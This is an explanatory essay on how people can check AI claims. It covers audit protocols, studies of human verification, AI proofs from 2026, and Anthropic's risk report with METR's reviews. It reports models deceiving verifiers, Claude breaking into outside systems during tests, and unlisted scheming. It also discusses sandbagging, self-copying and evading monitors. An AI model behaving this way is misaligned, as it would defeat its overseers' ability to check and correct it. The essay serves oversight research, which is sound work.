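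Suppose an AI system has to decide which laws a company has broken, and the answer depends on thousands of small judgements about documents. The system first commits to a complete record of those judgements and the calculation that follows from them. The overseer's software reads only small pieces of the record to check that it leads to the stated answer, then compares a random sample of the judgements with what a human would decide.

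A dishonest system might invent pieces of the record as the software requests them, fitting each one to the earlier questions. To prevent this, the software returns the system to its saved state before every question, so the system answers each one with no memory of the others.

A small sample is enough only if the answer is robust, meaning that it stays the same unless more than a share ε of the judgements are wrong. If a robust answer is false, more than that share must be wrong, and the formula for random audits gives the chance of finding at least one error. With an ε of 30%, ten checks miss all the errors less than 3% of the time, and 80 checks less than once in a trillion. But if one wrong judgement among thousands can change the answer, a small sample will probably miss it.

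Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits, with a simple image classifier in place of the human judge. The answer depended on a majority of up to 67 million judgements, and the software typically had to check only about 80 of them. The researchers chose images for which the answer was robust. They point out that for a simple majority, the overseer could have sampled the judgements without help from the AI system. They have not tried the protocol on the more complicated calculations it is meant for.

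It also requires the overseer to have the whole calculation written out in advance and to restore everything the AI system can remember. If the system can save notes in a file that the overseer does not restore, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Checking the hospital's argument

To check the argument that the chatbot is safe, the hospital would need a verdict on each atomic claim and a record of which claims each conclusion depends on, including whether it needs all of them or only most. Someone would also have to judge separately whether each conclusion would follow if all the claims it depends on were true. The overseer might then notice that the errors nurses miss could be the most dangerous ones, or that a conclusion depends on the order or framing of true facts. Ought's participants often got such judgments wrong, so an opponent should be free to explain in its own words what is missing.

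The hospital could then use the weights to decide what to check. Suppose the argument depends on the test questions resembling real ones and on most of 90 earlier studies showing that nurses catch wrong doses. The AI system says that 60 of them do. The claim about the test questions gets a weight of 1 and each of the 60 studies a weight of 1/15, so the total is 5. If the hospital picked a claim to check in proportion to its weight, it would pick the test questions one time in five and any particular study one time in 75. If it picked from the 61 claims with equal probability, it would pick the test questions one time in 61.

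In a proof with 200 essential steps, every step has the same weight, so the weights don't help find the bad one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems might handle such arguments separately, using debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence and software to check every step of the mathematics.

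## Can people certify by small checks what they could not have produced?

The debate protocols assume that the judge is right about the last step, and they need a second AI system to point out errors. An overseer often has only one AI system and limited time to check a claim, and sometimes misreads the text. Zhang and colleagues worked out when such an overseer can still reach a reliable verdict by asking for details and checking them one at a time. Their model comes from interactive proofs, an area of computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier.

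### How passed checks add up

The claim and the records it refers to stay fixed throughout the review. In each round, the person chooses something to check, the AI system supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. Each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out first.

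A passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, however the AI system answered. Asking the system to explain itself can help the person decide what to check next, but it adds no evidence. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

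*p* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*p*. To keep the probability of accepting a false claim at or below δ, the person accepts a claim only once the evidence reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a δ of 5%. Suppose a correct check catches a false claim half the time and the person performs 96% of checks correctly. Then *p* is 0.52, and the evidence is about 14 after four passes and 26 after five, so the person accepts the claim after the fifth.

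The first guarantee covers false claims:

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ δ

It holds whatever strategy the AI system uses, because the evidence for a false claim does not grow on average. This evidence rises by a factor of 1/*p* with probability at most *p*, and otherwise drops to zero. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

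The second guarantee covers true claims, and this one does require an honest AI system. Let *a* be the lowest chance that the system answers a question adequately, and *n* the number of passes needed. If *a* and *c* are the same in every round,

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (*ac*)ⁿ

With an *a* of 99% and the other numbers as before, the chance is at least 78%.

Both guarantees depend on the number of checks. Another check makes the review more likely to reject a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one because of a bad answer or a slip. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a correct check catches a false claim 80% of the time, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and drops by 0.1 percentage points each round. To accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones, the review must have between two and eleven checks. If the person has a fixed amount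 of effort, a longer review also leaves less of it for each check.

### A schedule and a matrix product

Zhang and colleagues' conference schedule has ten sessions. The organiser has to confirm that the speakers and room for each session are available, and that no two sessions need the same speaker or the same room at once. This makes 100 easily checked requirements: one for each session and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions.

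Suppose the schedule has exactly one conflict and the organiser draws requirements at random, with repeats allowed. A 95% chance of finding the conflict takes 299 draws, by the formula for random audits, which is about three times as many checks as going through the whole list once. Drawing without repeats would take 95, only slightly fewer than checking the whole list.

Human error makes this worse. If the organiser performs only 90% of checks correctly, the review needs 332 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is then at most 0.9³³², or less than one in a quadrillion. Following up suspicious entries instead of choosing checks at random may well find a conflict sooner, but the guarantee counts only random checks. If only one check in five is random, the review needs 1,663 passes.

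Small checks work far better on the product of two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Suppose an AI system multiplies matrices *A* and *B* and reports the answer *C*. Multiplying them again by the usual method would take about a billion multiplications if each has 1,000 rows and columns. Freivalds' test, published in 1977, avoids this:

1. Pick a random column *t* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *t*, then multiply *A* by the result.
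3. Multiply *C* by *t*.
4. Reject *C* if the two final columns differ.

A round takes about three million multiplications. Here is a small case with a mistake in it:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| *B* | 2, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Reported *C* | 4, 4 | 10, 9 |

The last number in *C* should be 8. If *t* is (0, 1), *B* times *t* is (0, 2), and *A* times that is (4, 8). *C* times *t* is (4, 9), so the test catches the mistake. It also catches it if *t* is (1, 1), but not if *t* is (1, 0) or (0, 0).

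The test catches any wrong answer at least half the time. If the number in row *j* and column *k* of *C* is wrong, switching the *k*th entry of *t* between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two final columns in row *j*, so that difference can be zero for at most one of the two settings. Five correctly performed rounds therefore leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of accepting a wrong product, and 20 rounds leave less than one in a million, however large the matrices are.

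Zhang and colleagues also compared the test with multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices directly, giving both methods the same total effort and an exact calculator. They aimed to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of right ones. With the human error rates they assumed, five rounds of the test meet both targets, while four accept too many wrong products and six no longer guarantee accepting enough right ones. Direct multiplication misses the first target because it accepts 6.2% of wrong products. But it meets both targets if they assume it is half as mentally demanding, so the advantage of small checks depends on how hard people find each task, which nobody has measured.

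Small checks are powerful when the task spreads an error across many of them. The matrix test does much better than the schedule check because each round combines entries from all over the table, so a single wrong number makes at least half of the possible checks fail, while a conflict in the schedule makes only one in 100 fail.

Parts of the hospital's report have this property to some extent. If the chatbot's true error rate on the 2,000 questions were 6% instead of the reported 3%, at least 60 answers would have to be wrongly marked. A pharmacist who correctly re-marked 99 randomly chosen answers would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. But if three wrong doses for infants had been marked correct, each would be harder to find than the conflict in the schedule. The hospital also has no complete list of requirements to sample from for checking the claim that the method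 is safe.

### Simulations with AI verifiers

Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on language models, without human participants. One model, the prover, answered multiple-choice questions and supported its answers with checkable subclaims. A second model, the verifier, challenged the weakest part and then accepted or rejected the answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set from which they used 513. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

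| Questions | Prover | Verifier | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
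| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Haiku was a useful verifier on the first set of questions. On the harder set, it accepted false answers at least as often as true ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was true. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have challenged only the claims it partly understood. Gemini 3.1 Pro could still tell true answers from false ones on the harder set, but it accepted more than a third of the false ones.

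In a further test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet deliberately defended a wrong answer to every question. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to stay convincing, Haiku accepted 9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These low rates are reassuring, but the test covered only two ways of deceiving a verifier, and a system trained to deceive might find better ones.

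The verifiers in these experiments chose their own questions and used no threshold, so the results do not test the guarantees. They show what happens when verifiers hold a conversation instead of running checks with a known chance of catching an error, as most people do when they question a chatbot today.

### What explanations do to people's judgement

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with 80 online workers that compared explanations from a language model with search results as aids to fact-checking. People worked faster with the explanations but relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that such explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the retrieved passages.

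Giving people time to question the model does not necessarily solve this. For *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer questions on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-choice questions and could discuss them with GPT-3.5. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time. Its own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

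Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by copying its answers. In the 192 cases where the model was wrong, participants still ended with the right answer in 72 (38%). Given the overall score, this implies that they were right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. Their questioning helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still accepted most of the wrong ones.

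Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations that ended with the right answer even though the model had given a wrong one. In 20 of them, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40 others, the participants had got the model to contradict itself, or had pieced the right answer together from its replies to different questions.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong. Overall they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to establish a benefit. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. An overseer who has looked something up may therefore feel more certain without being better informed.

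Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Successful participants may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and copied the model when they did not. That strategy works only while people know things the model does not, so the original result is weaker evidence about overseeing more capable systems than it first seemed.

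Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether a model's justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, a property they call error verifiability. Their score is a form of balanced accuracy. They sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader who saw only the answer judged it correctly. The score is the average share of correct verdicts across the groups once readers see the justification:

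*v* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4

A reader who accepts every answer gets full marks on the two groups of right answers and none on the two groups of wrong answers, for a score of 0.5.

In a small study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-level mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The students could evidently solve many of the problems themselves. The justifications did help language models that had to judge without first reasoning, raising their accuracy from 55% to 85%. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, because an overseer of a stronger system is more like those models than like the students.

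But Zhu and colleagues also found that the errors of more capable models tend to be harder to spot. They compared seven models on five sets of questions, using language models as readers. The more accurate models usually had lower scores, mainly because the readers did worse on wrong answers. One cause may be training a model on people's preferences between answers, which can make all its justifications more fluent, including the wrong ones. Another may be that strong models make mistakes mostly on hard questions, where errors are hard for anyone to spot.

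Adding information from outside the justifications helped, but rewriting them in a clearer style or adding expressions of doubt where the model was least confident did not reliably help. For mathematics, the researchers had a model compare the justification with other answers to the same problem and mark the disagreements, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, they split the justification into atomic claims and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark the false ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. However, Claude was far stronger than the small models whose answers it checked, and there is no stronger model to check the most capable system.

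### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the most favourable case for people checking work they could not have done, and AI systems produced several examples in 2026. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. According to the conjecture, it then never sends any two points to the same place, even if they are far apart.

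The counterexample turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three new numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), since every term with *x* or *y* in it vanishes. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, and the first formula gives

(−1/2)³ × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

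The other two formulas give zero, so both points end up in the same place. The remaining check, that the determinant is −2 everywhere, takes a longer but routine calculation.

In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls the verification extremely quick but thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the formulas. For the determinant to be constant, 1,299 coefficients have to vanish, while a typical polynomial of this degree has only 120 to adjust. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with proof-checking software in an entry dated the day of the announcement. People could therefore be certain of the result before they understood why the formulas work. That explanation came later, and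 Tao says he still has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for one step.

When an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, readers had no such shortcut for checking the proof. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane grows only barely faster than *n*. The model proved that for some arrangements the number of such pairs grows at least as fast as *n* to a fixed power greater than 1. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified proof in which this power exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Nobody could see such a small difference by drawing points and counting pairs, so readers had to follow the whole argument.

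Nine mathematicians confirmed the AI system's proof, shortened it and made it more general. One of them noticed that a single prime number is enough at a stage where the system had used several. They could follow the argument because it combines known tools from number theory, though nobody had thought to combine them this way. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, listed what a person would have needed to find the proof: a lot of time spent on the problem, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, the idea of moving Erdős's construction into other number systems, and knowledge of a specialised theory. Of these, a person checking the proof needed only knowledge of the theory.

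This way of checking is hard to extend to many results. It relied on nine leading mathematicians who were willing to work on the problem, which was one of the best known in its field. The Decoder quotes Tao's phrase "proof indigestion" for what happens when AI systems generate and verify proofs faster than people can understand and explain them.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

A third result concerns the exponent of matrix multiplication, the smallest power ω for which two *n*-by-*n* matrices can be multiplied in roughly *n*^ω steps. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, well below the previous record of about 2.37. Anyone who doubts such a method can examine it directly, and Shpilka (2026) soon wrote one out in full in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November, OpenAI released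 a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. No example can establish this, because the claim covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

The November paper is 111 pages long. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that it came with a partial machine-checked proof. OpenAI had written this part in Lean, a language for stating mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. Such a program, called a proof checker, is as reliable on the last step of a long proof as on the first. It also catches flaws in obfuscated arguments, because it rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow.

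*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) was published by Go Check Yourself, a website that audits mathematical results. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof from its 592 modules, and two separately written checkers then accepted all 95,910 definitions and theorems in it. Go Check Yourself also looked for hidden assumptions, because a Lean proof can start from an unproved statement.

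Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. On the way to its main result, the proof shows that deciding whether all the items in a list are different takes more than a fixed number of steps per item. The formal version covers an abstract kind of network. OpenAI had not formalised the result for Boolean circuits, the standard mathematical model of computer hardware, which many readers would care about more. Go Check Yourself wrote and checked a further proof that connects the two models. It also constructed circuits of reasonable size that perform the task, because a statement about every circuit that performs it would be trivially true if no such circuit existed.

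People may also overlook what a correct proof establishes. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), nobody at OpenAI noticed that this intermediate step settled a question about circuits that had been open since the 1970s. Two outside mathematicians spotted it after publication.

The hospital could use a proof checker on the part of its software that converts units. Suppose the AI system proves that the converter is correct for every input, but someone has defined a milligram as 100 micrograms instead of 1,000. The checker will accept the proof, and the software will turn a dose of 500 micrograms into 5 milligrams, ten times too much. A nurse could find this mistake by reading one line, without following the proof. But to prove that the chatbot is safe, the hospital would first have to define "safe" just as exactly, and a proof checker cannot check whether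 a definition covers everything that could harm a patient.

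## What can be done with claims that no source, record or test can settle?

Some claims are still neither confirmed nor refuted after every check described so far. Most are forecasts, explanations of past events, judgments of importance, or assurances about an AI system's own safety. For example, a proof checker can confirm that a unit converter matches its definition, but not that the hospital's chatbot will be safe on the wards. An overseer can usually check the facts behind such a claim, but then has to judge how well they support it.

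### What the checks leave over

Suppose the AI system forecasts that the chatbot will give fewer than ten wrong doses a month. The hospital can check the error rate and the number of questions behind this forecast. It can also check whether events the system called 90% likely happened about 90% of the time. The hospital still has to assume that next year's questions will resemble last year's. A good record on everyday events is also weak evidence about rare ones, because few forecasts of rare events have been tested.

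Explanations of past events are harder to test than claim (c) in the hospital's report, because nobody can rerun the past. Suppose wrong doses fell by a third after nurses began using the chatbot, and the proposed explanation is that the chatbot caused the fall. The hospital can confirm the fall and check whether wrong doses also fell on wards without the chatbot. A similar fall there would count strongly against the explanation. If wrong doses fell only where nurses used the chatbot, someone must still rule out other differences, such as a new pharmacist on those wards.

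Judgments of importance depend on values as well as facts. The hospital can count the chatbot's errors about infants, but the count does not determine how many minor errors are as bad as one serious one. Researchers have the same difficulty deciding which questions are worth asking. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, observe that AI agents asked to invent physics problems dwell on details that people may find uninteresting. They say they cannot quantify this impression and that physicists do not fully agree on what is interesting. An overseer can at least check whether weighing the same facts differently would change a decision.

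A claim that an AI system is safe covers situations nobody has observed, and the system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Overseers can usefully check whether the safeguards were switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. But a filter that is running may still miss a dangerous request.

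### Anthropic's argument that its models were safe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an unusually detailed assurance that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of 15 July. The assessment mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, Model 2. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had called this risk very low in February.

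*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Under this definition, such understanding might require tools that do not exist yet, so no current test could show directly that a model is free of misalignment.

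Anthropic considers eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. A model might hold back effort on safety research or sabotage particular projects. It might plant hidden weaknesses in code or corrupt the training data of later models. It might copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It might interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

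The report divides the risk from these pathways among three kinds of misalignment and adds up the results:

risk = sum of (chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

"Pervasive" misalignment would appear in many kinds of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in particular ones. The table shows Anthropic's ratings and the numbered claims that support them.

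| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is sufficient. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Claim 1, on which much of the argument depends, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight.

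Splitting up the argument this way lets critics say exactly where they disagree. thezvi accepts Claim 1 for now but rejects Claim 7, because having an answer to eight listed dangers is weak evidence about an unlisted one. thezvi also rejects Claim 6, because a company that had failed to notice pervasive misalignment would probably not have prevented the harm.

The formula can make the risk look smaller than it is if one mistake affects several of its terms, and the report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. To take invented numbers, suppose Anthropic puts the chance of some kind of misalignment at 1% and the share of harm not prevented at 10%. Multiplying them gives an expected harm of 0.1% of the possible harm. If Claim 1 is false, the true figures might be 10% and 80%, which give 8%. A one-in-ten chance that Claim 1 is false would raise the expected figure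 to 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 8%, or about 0.9%, nine times the original.

Claim 5 depends on monitoring. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause harm would probably try many times, and that its monitors would catch at least one attempt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material for outside evaluators. In these, they found a fourth break-in, from January.

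Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring about incidents of that kind, because they leave traces such as web addresses. It is weaker evidence about whether a model quietly puts less effort into safety research.

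### What METR could check

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its risk report and describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They could read examples that the public version leaves out, but they had less access than Anthropic has since said it will give outside evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

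Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. Outsiders can test capability more easily than motives, because they can give a model difficult tasks and see where it fails, though this doesn't work if the model fails deliberately. But limited capability is a temporary reason for confidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

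Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious objection even if the conclusion is correct. Suppose an outsider initially puts the probability of high risk at 20%, and Anthropic's methods would produce a "low" rating in 95% of cases where the risk is low and 80% of cases where it is high. A "low" rating should then reduce the outsider's estimate only to about 17%. If the methods produced that rating in just 10% of high-risk cases, the estimate should fall below 3%.

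The examples left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who checked every claim in the public report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, like readers of the accurate texts that mislead by omission. The public can take METR's word that the examples matter, but cannot judge how much.

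Giving evaluators more access does not necessarily help the public check their conclusions. Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and a lot of other unpublished data with METR for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its separate assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

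### Reasoning that models do not write down

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of error or deception. In Epoch AI's experiment, only the working transcripts showed that the models knew their reruns would inflate the results.

This record helps only if models write down the reasoning that matters. Anthropic's definition of misalignment, as thezvi quotes it, also covers a model that schemes within a single forward pass (the calculation that produces one token), even if the output looks harmless. An overseer would find no trace of such scheming in the written reasoning.

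If an AI system doesn't show how it found a formal proof, that matters little, because software can check the proof. Missing reasoning matters much more when the system recommends one treatment over another or reports that an experiment is safe. The overseer can ask for an explanation afterwards, but an explanation written in response might not describe how the system reached its conclusion.

Claim 1 in Anthropic's report depends on how much models can do without leaving such a record. According to thezvi, Anthropic's evidence is that its models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at omitting things from their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. thezvi expects the claim to become less true over time, and Anthropic acknowledges that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic would therefore need to retest the claim for each new model.

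### When the human answer is wrong

Even a claim with a recorded answer can be hard to settle if that answer is wrong. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems with answers that were hard to guess. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, got 49 right.

The model scored lower in the first round of marking. When the researchers asked the experts about several answers marked wrong, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, the model's answers turned out to be right in every such case. Two other problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers accepted more than one answer. A mismatch with the answer key can therefore mean that the model is wrong, the key is wrong, or the question is ambiguous.

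Errors in an answer key limit what any score can show. If five of 50 reference answers are wrong, a perfect system scores 90%, while one that has learned to repeat the experts' mistakes scores 100%. Training a system on this key would penalise it for answering those five questions correctly.

The problem grows as the system improves. Suppose the experts are wrong on 8% of questions, a weak system on 40% and a strong one on 2%, and that their errors are independent and two wrong answers never match. When a system disagrees with the experts' answer key, the weak system is right only about 11% of the time and the strong one about 80%. An overseer who always sided with the key in these disagreements would therefore go from being usually right to being usually wrong as the system improved.

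The same difficulty affects FActScore's comparisons with Wikipedia, expert marking in sandwiching experiments, and methods that use human labels to limit false passes. Methods of this last kind guarantee only agreement with the labels, which may be wrong.

A disagreement between the answer key and the AI system should therefore lead to a recheck of both answers. A second expert could compare the two solutions without knowing which came from the system, so that neither its reputation nor its persuasiveness decides the outcome. This takes expert time, and it works only while experts can recognise their mistakes once someone points them out. It also misses errors that the key and the system share, which are a real possibility in *TheoPhysEval* because some of the experts used AI tools when writing their solutions.

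### Deciding without an answer

An overseer can label a claim "unresolved" instead of calling it true or false. This avoids treating missing evidence as disproof, which would often be a mistake. Annotators could not settle about 42% of chatbots' claims by web search, and many of the "not verified" numbers in AI agents' papers were correct. The label is more useful if the overseer adds a best guess, a judgment of how well the evidence supports the claim, and a note of what would settle it.

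METR's reviews separate its best guess about whether a claim is true from its assessment of the argument for that claim. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low, a finding that left open whether the conclusion was true. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had become too capable for the tests.

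The label can also encourage an AI system to write claims that nobody can check. Suppose developers give a system one point for each confirmed claim, take away four for each refuted one and ignore unresolved ones. If the system is less than 80% sure of a claim, it will score better on average by making the claim too vague to check. Penalising unresolved claims would discourage this, but it would also discourage honest statements about uncertain matters.

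Waiting for outcomes works best when they are frequent and easy to see. If the hospital sees no serious error in *n* answers, it can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 answers with no serious error seen. If staff notice only half of all serious errors, the same 30,000 answers rule out only a rate above 1 in 5,000. Any errors made while the hospital waits can harm patients. Waiting is useless for a catastrophic risk if the first clear evidence would be the catastrophe itself.

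Experiments can provide evidence sooner. Scientists often test a theory they cannot observe directly by working out what else would happen if it were true and looking for that. The hospital could use the chatbot on a randomly chosen half of its wards and have pharmacists check every dose before a nurse gives it. An AI developer could deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether its monitors detect the misbehavior. Anthropic has trained misaligned models on purpose, and concludes from this only that unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" in the models it covers.

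Experiments call for caution, because misbehaviour planted by researchers may be easier to find than misbehaviour that arises by itself. A model may also realise that it is being tested, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment. Experiments can also do harm. All four of Claude's break-ins happened during tests of its hacking abilities, after a setup mistake connected the models to the internet.

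Journalists can decline to rule on a forecast, but if the hospital declines to use the chatbot, it keeps its present rate of dosing errors. Suppose a safe chatbot would prevent 40 serious errors a year and an unsafe one would cause 400 more. Using it reduces errors on average if the chance that it is unsafe is below

40 / (40 + 400) = 9%

The hospital can therefore decide without settling whether the chatbot is safe, as long as it can judge whether the chance that the chatbot is unsafe is above or below 9%. If staff would notice the extra errors and withdraw an unsafe chatbot within a month, it would cause about 33 errors instead of 400, and the 9% limit would rise to about 55%.

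A developer may be unable to withdraw a model that has copied itself to outside computers. Until the developer has better evidence, it can deny the model access to the systems it would need to copy itself, but this also rules out any useful work the model could have done on those systems.
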